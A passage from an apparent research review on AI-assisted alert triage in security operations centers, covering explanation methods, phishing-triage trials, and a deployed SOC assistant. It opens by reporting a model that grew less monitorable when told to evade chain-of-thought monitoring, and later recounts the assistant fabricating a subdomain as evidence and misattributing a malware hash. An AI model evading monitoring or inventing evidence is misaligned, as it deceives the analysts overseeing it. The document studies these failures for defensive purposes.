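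Researchers distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines as whether a reader can use the reasoning to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. Monitorability is a less demanding standard because the reasoning can omit a lot as long as the incriminating part is present and readable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring.

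### Explanations of classifier scores

A classifier writes no reasoning, but many tools list the features that contributed most to its score. LIME and SHAP are two common methods for calculating these contributions, which researchers call feature attributions. Imagine a classifier with two features, whether a connection goes to a tunnel domain and whether it takes place at night:

| Features present | Score |
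|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Night only | 0.20 |
| Tunnel domain only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

SHAP divides the difference between a reference score and the alert's score among the features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average effect:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, S is the set of features already added, and v is the score with only those features present. For an alert with both features, adding the tunnel domain first raises the score by 0.30, and adding it second raises it by 0.50, so its contribution is the average, 0.40. The night-time connection raises the score by 0.10 if added first and 0.30 if added second, so its contribution is 0.20. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

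LIME creates altered copies of the alert, has the classifier score them and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, and the fitted weights become the explanation. If LIME gives almost no weight to the copy that lacks both features, the tunnel domain gets about 0.50 and the night-time connection about 0.30. SHAP's numbers differ for the same classifier and alert, though both calculations are correct. SHAP averages over every order in which the features can be added, while LIME describes how the classifier behaves close to this alert.

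The same calculation can also fail for a particular alert. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) warns that LIME's results can be unstable and that its weighted sum may not fit the classifier well.

An explanation of an AI's prediction can mislead the analyst who reads it. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods for computer security, reports that one method, LIME, gave every feature a very low weight for almost all the network connections examined. According to the review, the low weights meant that LIME's confidence in the prediction was low, given the cases around it. An analyst would naturally conclude instead that none of the features mattered much and that similar connections should get the same label.

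*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) measured how stable five methods' explanations were on Android malware, including between nearly identical classifiers. For identifying malware families, LIME and SHAP both had a stability of about 0.85, where higher scores mean more similar explanations. Another method, LEMNA, averaged below 0.4. With an unstable method, a routine update to a classifier could change the reasons an analyst sees even if the verdicts stayed the same.

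*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most important features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk decisions about cloud sessions. But the paper also states that its version of SHAP can't run on the model that made those decisions. It doesn't resolve this contradiction, so the figure deserves little weight.

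Even if the two methods agreed, the classifier could still be wrong. Both describe associations inside the classifier, and *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that these don't establish what caused an event or whether the features make sense as evidence. A large contribution from "night" means that the classifier raises its score at night. The analyst can confirm the hour in the log, but the attribution doesn't show that an attacker was at work or that the hour is good evidence of an attack.

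### This alert and the next one

For a single alert, the analyst can check most of an explanation without knowing whether it shows how the model reached its verdict. The analyst can find false claims by checking each one against the relevant log entry, whether the model relied on the claim or added it afterwards. The analyst then has to decide whether the true claims are enough evidence to close the alert.

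Faithfulness matters when the analyst uses an explanation to predict how the AI will treat other alerts. Suppose the AI has closed 20 tunnel alerts, each time citing a student's device, and every citation was correct. The analyst may reasonably infer that the AI would escalate the same traffic from a payroll machine, and stop reading its tunnel verdicts. But if the servers' clean reputation actually decided all 20 cases, the AI could close the payroll alert too. Checking the facts in the 20 explanations would not have revealed this.

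Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by this kind of prediction. In one case, in 26 of 30 attempts at describing a short program, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that one of the program's functions could return. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. A reader could have found the error by doing the arithmetic, but would have needed the right explanation to predict which other programs would cause it.

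Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. An AI agent had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behavior, and its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The researchers point out that anyone with access to the model can make the change and see what happens.

A SOC could do this with its own AI. It would take a resolved tunnel alert, change only the student in the portal's response to the payroll department, and rerun the investigation. It would then restore the student, remove the colleague's comment and run it again. Each version, including the original, needs repeated runs because the verdicts can vary. Suppose the AI closes the original alert in 28 of 30 runs, the payroll version in 27 and the version without the comment in 6. The comment is then driving the verdict,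 even if the AI's explanation cites the student.

AIDA cost 11 cents per alert in its benchmark, so those 90 runs would cost about $10. A SOC could afford that for its most frequent types of alert but not for every ticket, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The test also covers only influences that someone has thought of changing.

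## Controlled experiments with analysts and AI advice

To measure how an AI's verdict affects analysts, researchers need cases with known answers and comparable groups of analysts, only some of whom see the AI's output. Rerunning an alert with one detail changed can show what drives the verdict, but not how it affects analysts. Few controlled experiments exist for security work, and the most informative one is about phishing emails.

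### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies let employees report suspicious emails to the SOC, and most of the reported emails are harmless. Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts these reports and writes a short reason for each verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it for Microsoft with 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each of them classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, using screenshots, lists of links, attachments and the message text. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

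- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict and reason for every email. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the aware group but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. To create a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a generic reason that suited a harmless email of the same type. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the reason the agent had given for a real one. He made sure nothing in the borrowed reason obviously contradicted the email.

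Each queue contained four attacks the agent had caught, 19 harmless emails it had cleared, one planted false negative and one planted false positive. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates in the queue. These analysts therefore knew much more about their AI's accuracy than most SOC analysts do.

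### Productivity and accuracy

Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and were up to 77% more accurate. Both figures are estimates, because nobody in the trial worked as analysts do with Microsoft's product, where the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts review only the rest. Bono combined the aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the others, and for these figures he assumed that the agent makes no errors.

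Most of the gain comes from opening fewer emails. In the original collection, 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, so an analyst with unsorted reports opens more than eight emails for each attack. A perfect agent would leave the analyst only the attacks to open. Bono applies the same calculation to the blind group and attributes 83% of the gain to this filtering and 17% to the verdicts and reasons.

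On large samples, Microsoft measured the agent's precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks it catches) at close to 80%. With those values, the gain in attacks found per minute falls from 6.5 times to 5.0 times, and to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

The 77% refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With the less accurate agent, the improvement is 48%, and all of it comes from precision, which rises from 42% to 88%. Average recall falls from 79% to 70%. Bono found no significant difference in recall after adjusting for the analysts' experience, and concluded that the agent's productivity gains do not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a loss of several percentage points. There is reason to expect such a loss, because if the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm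 88% of those, only about 70% of attacks are both caught and confirmed.

Bono reports how accurately the aware and control groups classified each kind of email when they reviewed the whole queue. Those rates work out to about 83% of emails classified correctly by the aware group and about 68% by the control group. Both groups caught roughly four of the five attacks, but the aware group raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Analysts did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have scored higher by copying all its verdicts, because the agent was right on 92% of the emails even with its planted errors.

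### Wrong "benign" verdicts

The averages hide a large difference between the agent's two kinds of error:

| Agent's verdict and analyst's answer | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious"; analyst also answered "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Wrong "malicious"; analyst also answered "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "benign"; analyst also answered "benign" | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "benign"; analyst also answered "benign" | 46% | 17% |

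The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how often unaided analysts gave the same answer as the agent. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed the planted attack, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. Some of the 26 would have missed it anyway, but the gap of 29 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

Signal detection theory separates two things that could have changed here: how well analysts distinguish attacks from harmless emails, and how readily they answer "malicious". Let H be the share of attacks that analysts call malicious, and F the share of harmless emails that they call malicious. Sensitivity is

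d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot distinguish the two kinds of email at all. The criterion is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

which is positive when people lean toward "benign" and negative when they lean toward "malicious". Bono doesn't report either measure. The table below is a calculation from his pooled rates for the emails that the agent had called benign:

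| | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks called malicious (H) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless emails called malicious (F) | 14% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Sensitivity (d′) is nearly the same in both groups, but the criterion shifts substantially. Analysts who saw a "benign" verdict answered "benign" more often for both harmless emails and attacks, with no sign that they had become better at telling the two apart. This calculation is rough because pooled rates average over people with different criteria, which can distort d′, and because each analyst saw only one planted attack.

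The result makes sense because all 20 emails in this part of the queue had the same verdict, so the verdict couldn't help anyone find the one attack among them. Only the written reasons could have helped, and they apparently didn't. However, Bono had chosen the reasons to suit the emails. When an agent misses a real attack, its explanation may contain a mistake an analyst can catch, such as the wrong domain name.

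The order of the emails may also have contributed. Aware analysts saw the flagged emails first and then a long run of mostly harmless ones, which could have made them less suspicious regardless of the verdicts. The blind group saw emails in the same kind of order but without verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper compares reliance only with the control group.

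For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between the groups was only 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp these verdicts, noting that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. The extra time is good evidence that they looked closely. The 6-point difference is weaker evidence because each analyst received only one planted false positive, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase. The trial therefore doesn't firmly establish that analysts respond differently to the two kinds of wrong verdict.

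### Was it a mistake to follow them?

Bono's scoring system gave four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email. On the 20 emails the agent called benign, the aware group averaged about 18.5 points and the control group 15.7. An analyst who accepted every benign verdict without opening any of the emails would have scored 19. The payments also rewarded speed, so the analysts had a sensible reason to agree with the agent.

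*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was right in the particular case, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the AI had the better expected outcome. An analyst who missed an attack after accepting a benign verdict that was 95% likely to be right failed by the first standard but may have acted reasonably by the second.

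Which strategy is better depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Compared with the control group, aware analysts cleared about four more harmless emails per queue but missed 0.29 more attacks, so the change was worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. A SOC that treats closing as the riskier decision, as Tsegai and colleagues instructed AIDA to do, might well consider a miss worse than that. The threshold depends on how often benign verdicts are wrong. It would be about 144 if one in 200 were wrong instead of one in 20.

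### Closing benign verdicts unseen

Bono concludes from the same results that analysts should not review emails the agent calls benign. Analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway, so their review takes time and adds little.

The agent does save analysts time. Aware analysts spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 minutes on each of the others. (The paper gives these figures in seconds, but they match its total for the 25 emails only as minutes.) Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week, 11.8% of them malicious, and its agent has 80% precision and recall, as in the trial queue. The agent flags about 118 emails, and analysts find 83 attacks among them, spending about four minutes per attack found. The agent closes the other 882 emails, which include about 24 attacks. Reviewing all 882 would take analysts more than 26 hours and, at the trial's rates, would catch 13 of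 those attacks, or one about every two hours.

But aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted attacks. Without human review, the SOC in this example would let 24 phishing emails through every week and have no record of them. It also couldn't tell if an update to the agent, or a new style of phishing, raised the number to 50.

The random audit suggested earlier for closed alerts would address the second problem with modest effort. A weekly sample of 100 would contain nearly three missed attacks on average, enough to roughly estimate the miss rate after a month or two. Phishing reports suit this method because so many of them are real attacks. Ordinary alerts would need much larger samples because misses are far rarer.

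The trial also gives a reason to hide the agent's verdict from the auditor, because analysts caught 83% of the planted attacks without it and only 54% with it. But one unaided analyst is not enough, because the control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious. An auditor with the same error rates would flag about 34 harmless emails in the sample along with two of the attacks, and someone more experienced would have to examine all 36 before the SOC could count the agent's errors.

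### Four styles of explanation

Microsoft's trial always showed the verdict and the reason together, so it can't separate their effects or compare ways of explaining the verdict. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four explanation styles at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each triaged 16 simulated alerts on a prototype dashboard, four with each style. Rajhans varied the order of the styles between participants.

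The first style showed the AI's confidence as bars and color gradients. The second was a written rationale of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the recommendation. An example might be that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The fourth was a hybrid that showed a confidence bar, with a written rationale available on request.

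| Style | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Changed first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Accuracy was significantly higher with the counterfactual and hybrid styles than with written rationales or the confidence display alone, but the difference between the counterfactual and hybrid styles was not significant. Participants found counterfactuals the most demanding. They read the written rationales quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. With the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details.

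The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that any of these styles is better than a verdict alone or no AI. The gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 of the 96 decisions made with each, and Rajhans advises caution because the sample is small.

The study's "trust calibration" score comes from a trust questionnaire, so a higher score means more trust. Whether that trust was justified depends on how often the AI was right, which the paper doesn't report. Trust and accuracy rise together in the table, as one would expect if explanations either helped people judge the AI's recommendations or simply made them follow an AI that was usually right.

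The software recorded each time a participant revised a first judgment after reading an explanation. Rajhans describes the hybrid's 23% as justified reversals, but the definition includes changes in either direction. Counting changes that corrected an error separately from changes that introduced one would have shown whether each style improved decisions or only made the AI more persuasive.

### When an explanation is worth reading

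Fok theorizes that experiments on explanations have had such mixed results because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This would help explain the gap between Microsoft's analysts and the agent they were checking. The analysts could see the agent's reasons but could not reliably identify its wrong verdicts.

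The two sample explanations that Bono prints differ in how easily an analyst could check them. In one, the agent judges an email malicious because it imitates a notification from DocuSign, a document-signing service, but links to a domain that DocuSign doesn't own. An analyst can confirm that by reading the link. In the other, the agent judges an email harmless because it looks like a normal newsletter and the agent found no sign of phishing. The analyst can check the sender's domain but would have to repeat the search to confirm the rest, as with benign verdicts in general. This may be one reason analysts followed wrong benign verdicts so often, although the trial didn't test it.

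People also decide whether checking is worth the trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested this in five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions, unlike in many earlier studies. A maze is a favorable case, because checking whether a proposed path reaches the exit is much easier than finding one. Like the model of checking effort described earlier, this suggests that explanations help when they make checking easier, for example by linking each claim to the log entry behind it.

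In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants received a recommendation from a statistical model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. Some also received GPT-4's analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation, presented either one fact at a time or all at once. The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance among the 134 participants on the income task or the 150 on the reoffending task.

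Li and colleagues suggest that the full set was too much to take in and that the random order of the single analyses hid the important ones. Their instructions to GPT-4 may be a simpler explanation. They asked it to explain how each fact supported the recommendation and told it the purpose was to increase trust in AI advice, so GPT-4 had to argue for the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. By Bayes' rule, an argument that is equally likely to accompany a correct verdict and an incorrect one doesn't change the odds that the verdict is correct. A SOC product that uses a language model to justify a classifier's score after the fact has the same problem.

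In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which analyses to show. It estimated the best answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone. It then showed only the analyses that, judging by earlier participants' behavior, would move the person toward that answer, and stopped when more were unlikely to help. Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell. This shows that selection matters, but the algorithm needed its own estimate of when the recommendation was wrong. If a SOC had such an estimate, it could simply tell the analyst that the verdict was doubtful.

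Checking the claims in an explanation also doesn't show an analyst what it leaves out. In the study by Kramer and others, for example, the fully automatic summaries often lacked critical details.

### Right answers without reasons

An analyst can more easily check an AI's reason for a verdict if they know what a good reason looks like. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether analysts can give such reasons themselves. The researchers searched two decades of research and found only one earlier study in which SOC staff had to justify their triage decisions, with four analysts.

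Twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe worked through six real cases from their own organization. They could use their usual tools but not AI. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why. Three reviewers then judged the explanations. A valid explanation had to show that the analyst understood the cause of the alert, or be useful to a colleague. Copying the name of the alert or writing that it looked suspicious did not count.

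The analysts classified the case correctly in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60 (37%). The abstract gives 39% because it leaves out decisions for which analysts wrote nothing. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so the 83% should be compared with the 67% an analyst would have scored by answering "false alarm" every time. The paper scores one of those four cases as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm. If the footnote is right, nine of the 60 answers scored as correct were wrong.

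The results varied a great deal between cases:

| Case | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from software developers | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check, with over 31,000 log events | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on the wireless network | 9 | 3 |
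| Malicious script in quarantine | 10 | 4 |

(The last column adds up to 23, one more than the paper's total.)

In the scanning case, analysts could look up the source address in the organization's asset database and find that it belonged to a scanner. In the developer case, the explanation depended on a firewall rule specific to that group. Eleven analysts recognized the traffic as harmless, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that the traffic had just felt normal. Many complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who explained well. The three best performers compared several log fields, checked them against the asset database and looked for related events.

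Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct decisions, but acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and explained it badly. Five minutes per case was also short compared with the earlier study, in which four analysts, who had to think aloud, took a median of ten minutes per alert.

These analysts had no AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have judged an AI's explanations, but it suggests they might have trouble spotting a wrong one. Suppose an agent closes the developer alert and gives a plausible but incorrect reason. An analyst who also believes the traffic is harmless, but doesn't know why, has little basis for rejecting that reason. Because the verdict happens to be right, nobody corrects the reason, and the analyst may accept it again when the same traffic comes from an attacker. When SOCs use old closing notes to teach an AI how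 to triage, the decisions in those notes are likely to be more reliable than the reasons.

### A fixed set of checks

Analysts can also improve without any AI explanation by following a set process. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, developed one with three senior security experts. It has 13 steps in four stages and doesn't prescribe a verdict. The analyst first considers whether the alert is relevant, including how specific the detection rule is and whether the device is within the SOC's remit. Next, the analyst checks the alert's history and other alerts around the same time. The analyst then examines the logs, the traffic and the affected machine, and finally looks for evidence of what the attack was and whether it succeeded.

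In a study by Kersten and colleagues, ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC each classified 80 alerts as worth escalating or not. Five were trained in the process and recorded a finding for every step, while the other five worked as usual. Two analysts in each group judged each of the 200 alerts, and the researchers had correct answers for 50 of them.

| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
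| Alerts worth escalating, classified correctly | 39 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Other alerts, classified correctly | 53 of 56 | 53 of 56 |
| All correct | 92% | 82% |

The improvement was entirely in the alerts that deserved escalation. One analyst without the process dismissed a connection to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because it contained only ten packets of data and the analyst assumed that "below 50" meant harmless, a cutoff that came from a different kind of attack. Others dismissed an alert because its type had nearly always been a false alarm. Analysts using the process expected the same, and one remarked that such alerts were never interesting, but the step of checking surrounding alerts led them to a related one from the same address.

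This pattern differs from the one in Microsoft's trial. With these pooled counts, d′ is about 2.8 with the process and 2.0 without, so the analysts seem to have become better at distinguishing attacks, not just more willing to escalate. The process group escalated more of the alerts without a known answer, 25 compared with 15. None of those alerts came from a planted attack, so most of the extra escalations were probably false alarms. Counting all of them as false alarms still gives a d′ of 2.6 with the process and 2.0 without.

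The experiment was small, and Kersten and colleagues did not assign analysts at random. The first five to join the SOC used the process and the next five did not. The process group also had extra training. The tier-2 analyst who drafted the process appears to have set the correct answers too, which could favor analysts who reason the same way. The researchers didn't measure how long the process took, which matters a lot to a SOC with a backlog.

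A fixed set of checks could reduce over-reliance on an AI if the analyst completes it before seeing the AI's verdict. Li and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people think more actively about a decision when they use an AI and may reduce over-reliance. The simplest version in a SOC would have analysts give their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Neither Bono nor Rajhans tested this. It can only work if the interface enforces this order, and in practice analysts may be free to open the AI whenever they like.

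Asking analysts to judge every alert before seeing the AI's verdict would use up much of the time the AI saves. A SOC could instead ask for this on a random share of alerts. It would then have the analyst's judgment from before and after seeing the verdict. Once it had established the right answers, it could count how often analysts changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the verdict, and how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

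## An AI assistant observed in a working operations center

In the fieldwork that supplied the tunnel alert, Banstola, Irving and colleagues recorded what analysts did with an AI's output in a working SOC. Analysts there sign the closing report and answer for it, whereas misjudging an alert in an experiment does not affect a real network.

During their 14 months as tier-1 analysts, two researchers from the University of South Florida built an assistant, the SOC AI Companion, around their own work. They opened it to other analysts on April 29, 2026. By July 31, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six had handled 100 of those. Use was voluntary. To reduce the risk of errors going unnoticed, the researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. The SOC's tier-1 analysts are students, though, and the ones chosen had worked there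 for at least six months.

### How the companion investigates

The companion runs on a language model inside the SOC, so no internal data leaves the network. It can call only a fixed set of functions, such as retrieving a ticket or searching the logs. None of these functions can change anything, so a bad run wastes only time.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, show an earlier version at work on an alert from November 2025. A university machine had contacted a domain that a detection rule linked to a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder hidden access. The companion took six steps:

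1. It searched the Splunk logs for traffic between the two addresses in the alert.
2. It looked up the domain and the server on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the server's address.
3. It searched Microsoft Sentinel for the internal address behind the connection.
4. It used the lease records to find the device that had this address.
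5. It found the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report that called the machine "likely compromised" and recommended isolating it.

The paper prints the records, so a reader can check the fourth step. The alert first fired at 19:22:11 UTC. The lease entry is timestamped 14:23:35 US Eastern time, or 19:23:35 UTC, 84 seconds later. The device may have been renewing its lease, and later traffic in the logs makes a mix-up unlikely. But that entry alone doesn't establish who had the address when the alert fired, so an analyst would want to see the previous entry before disconnecting someone's laptop.

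Analysts get a draft report with a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence, along with the investigation trace. They can ask questions, request more searches or start again. They can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of the searches and the layout of the report.

### Correct text that analysts wouldn't accept

At first, the companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one insisted on querying every tool again by hand. Analysts always attached screenshots of the sources to their own reports. The researchers therefore added an automated browser that opens the matching page and saves a screenshot whenever the companion looks something up. The first ticket with these screenshots dates from May 28.

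Analysts used the companion on 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks. The share rose to 47.9% in the last four weeks of the published figures, which run into August, and peaked at 65.4% in the final week.

Analysts also kept more of the assistant's text. The researchers compared the words in each draft with those in the analyst's closing report. Identical texts score 100%, while a report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it mentions the same addresses and devices. The median score rose from 50.0% before the screenshots to 96.7% afterwards.

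But there were only three tickets before the change, compared with 105 after it. Those three had a median of 50.0% and a mean of 66.0%, so two must have scored close to 50% and the other close to 100%. The baseline was therefore two rewritten reports and one accepted draft. The researchers treat the comparison as a description of what happened, not a controlled test.

Besides the screenshots, the researchers added a default prompt with a new report layout on July 17, close to the start of the last four weeks of usage figures. Layout seems to have mattered a good deal. The median score was only 69.8% on the 38 tickets that ran under the original prompt, although at least 35 of them came after screenshots were introduced. It was 98.2% on the 55 tickets for which analysts had written their own prompts, but those analysts may also have liked the companion more to begin with.

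Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts adopted the companion because they could verify its output quickly. The behavior of the analyst who repeated every query supports this. But the screenshots also saved work. When the companion returned only text, an analyst who had to attach images to the report still had to open each page, so the companion saved them little. Adding screenshots would have increased usage even if trust had stayed the same.

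### What a screenshot proves

The model could write a false sentence about a lookup, but it could not have produced the screenshot, because it handled only text and separate software captured the page. The screenshot is therefore good evidence that the browser reached the page and that the page displayed what is shown. The raw response in the investigation trace is equally independent of the model's writing, but the screenshot is easier to recognize at a glance and to attach to a ticket.

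The model gets its information from a query, and the browser visits the page separately to capture the image, so the image doesn't prove that the model received the same information or summarized it correctly. The model also chooses what to look up, and if it picks the wrong address, the analyst gets a genuine image of an irrelevant page. If the companion skips a lookup it should have made, there is no image to check.

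Analysts seem to have found the images useful but not always sufficient. They kept at least some of them in 95 of the 105 later tickets. They added at least one image of their own in 51 of all 108 tickets, which suggests that they had consulted something themselves in nearly half the cases.

### Content, verdict and recommendation

A high reuse score doesn't mean that an analyst agreed with the companion. An analyst can keep three pages of evidence and change one word of the verdict. Banstola and colleagues therefore counted three kinds of acceptance separately:

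- Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). On 35 of these they used it essentially word for word.
- They filed the same verdict as the companion on 72 tickets (67%).
- They kept its recommendation on 74 tickets (69%).

The recommendation figure overstates how often analysts accepted the companion's advice, because it includes 38 alerts that the companion called benign and recommended no action on, which left nothing to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times, or about half. In 20 of the tickets where they dropped it, they used nearly everything else in the draft.

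The verdicts compare as follows:

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Some of the disagreement is about what the labels mean. In four of the seven tickets that the companion labeled "malicious" and the analyst labeled "benign", the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic whose contents matched a known attack pattern. The companion's label described the traffic, while the analyst's described whether anything still needed attention, so both could be right. A SOC that hasn't settled which of the two a verdict describes will count such cases as errors by either the companion or the analyst.

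On 26 tickets, about a quarter of the total, the analyst changed the AI companion's verdict from "uncertain" to "benign", and the closing report no longer mentioned the uncertainty. The companion's logs still have the original verdict, but only the research team can read them, so a manager or colleague who opens the ticket later sees only the benign finding.

### The fact that wasn't in any tool

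Of those 26 tickets, 15 were Cloudflare tunnel alerts like the one from July 6. The companion's uncertainty was justified, because none of its tools could show how common tunnels are among the university's students. The analysts knew how common they are and closed the alerts.

Banstola and colleagues attribute the companion's hesitation to a missing prior rather than a failure of reasoning, so better logic would not have supplied the answer.

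However, the analysts' base rate was only an impression. An analyst who has closed every tunnel alert knows that tunnels are common, but not that they were all harmless, because nobody went back to check. A student's infected laptop would produce the same alert and owner record. At least one analyst wanted a firmer response to these domains and told the companion to "change the report to block trycloudflare".

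Analysts can give the companion local facts, but those need checking too. In one conversation, an analyst told it that everything under the university's own domain was not malicious. That may have been a fair correction for that ticket, but it would be dangerous as a standing instruction, because an intruder who takes over a university server operates from an address under that domain.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

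The clearest error in the 108 tickets concerned a Windows computer that had contacted a public service for finding out one's own internet address. The service is harmless, but password-stealing malware uses it to report where a victim is, so a detection rule fired. The companion reported a named piece of malware as though it were on the computer. Its evidence was a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that identifies the file. An analyst can test the claim in five steps:

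1. **State the claim exactly.** The draft implies that a file with this hash was on this computer.
2. **Find where the hash first appears.** It was in the alert's reference notes, which linked to the VirusTotal page for one such malware file as background. Nothing tied it to the computer.
3. **Work out what the lookup established.** The companion had looked up the hash on VirusTotal. The result could tell it about the file, but not about where the file was.
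4. **Name the record that would prove the claim.** A log entry from the computer with that hash would do it. The draft itself stated that the companion had found no matching process events there.
5. **Restate what is left.** A computer contacted a harmless service that malware sometimes uses.

The analyst closed the ticket as benign. It would still be worth checking that the computer's logs covered the right time, because the search for process events came back empty. A genuine screenshot of the VirusTotal page wouldn't have exposed the mistake, and would have made the false conclusion look better supported.

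In another ticket, the companion made up its evidence. The alert was about the tunnel pattern, and the draft named a specific subdomain of that form as suspicious, but the subdomain appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's response. It looked exactly like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from.

Software could catch that kind of invention by searching the alert and the raw responses for every domain, address and hash in a draft. The malware hash would pass this search because the alert did contain it. Catching both errors would require an interface that shows where each item came from, so that an analyst could tell a reference note from a log entry.

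Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a related mistake by an earlier version of the companion. An alert warned that a web request might be using a function called REVERSE for SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the request. The companion relied on the alert's label and on VirusTotal, called the request malicious and recommended isolating the machine. When told to examine the traffic record, which had been available from the start, it found a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

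### Time saved

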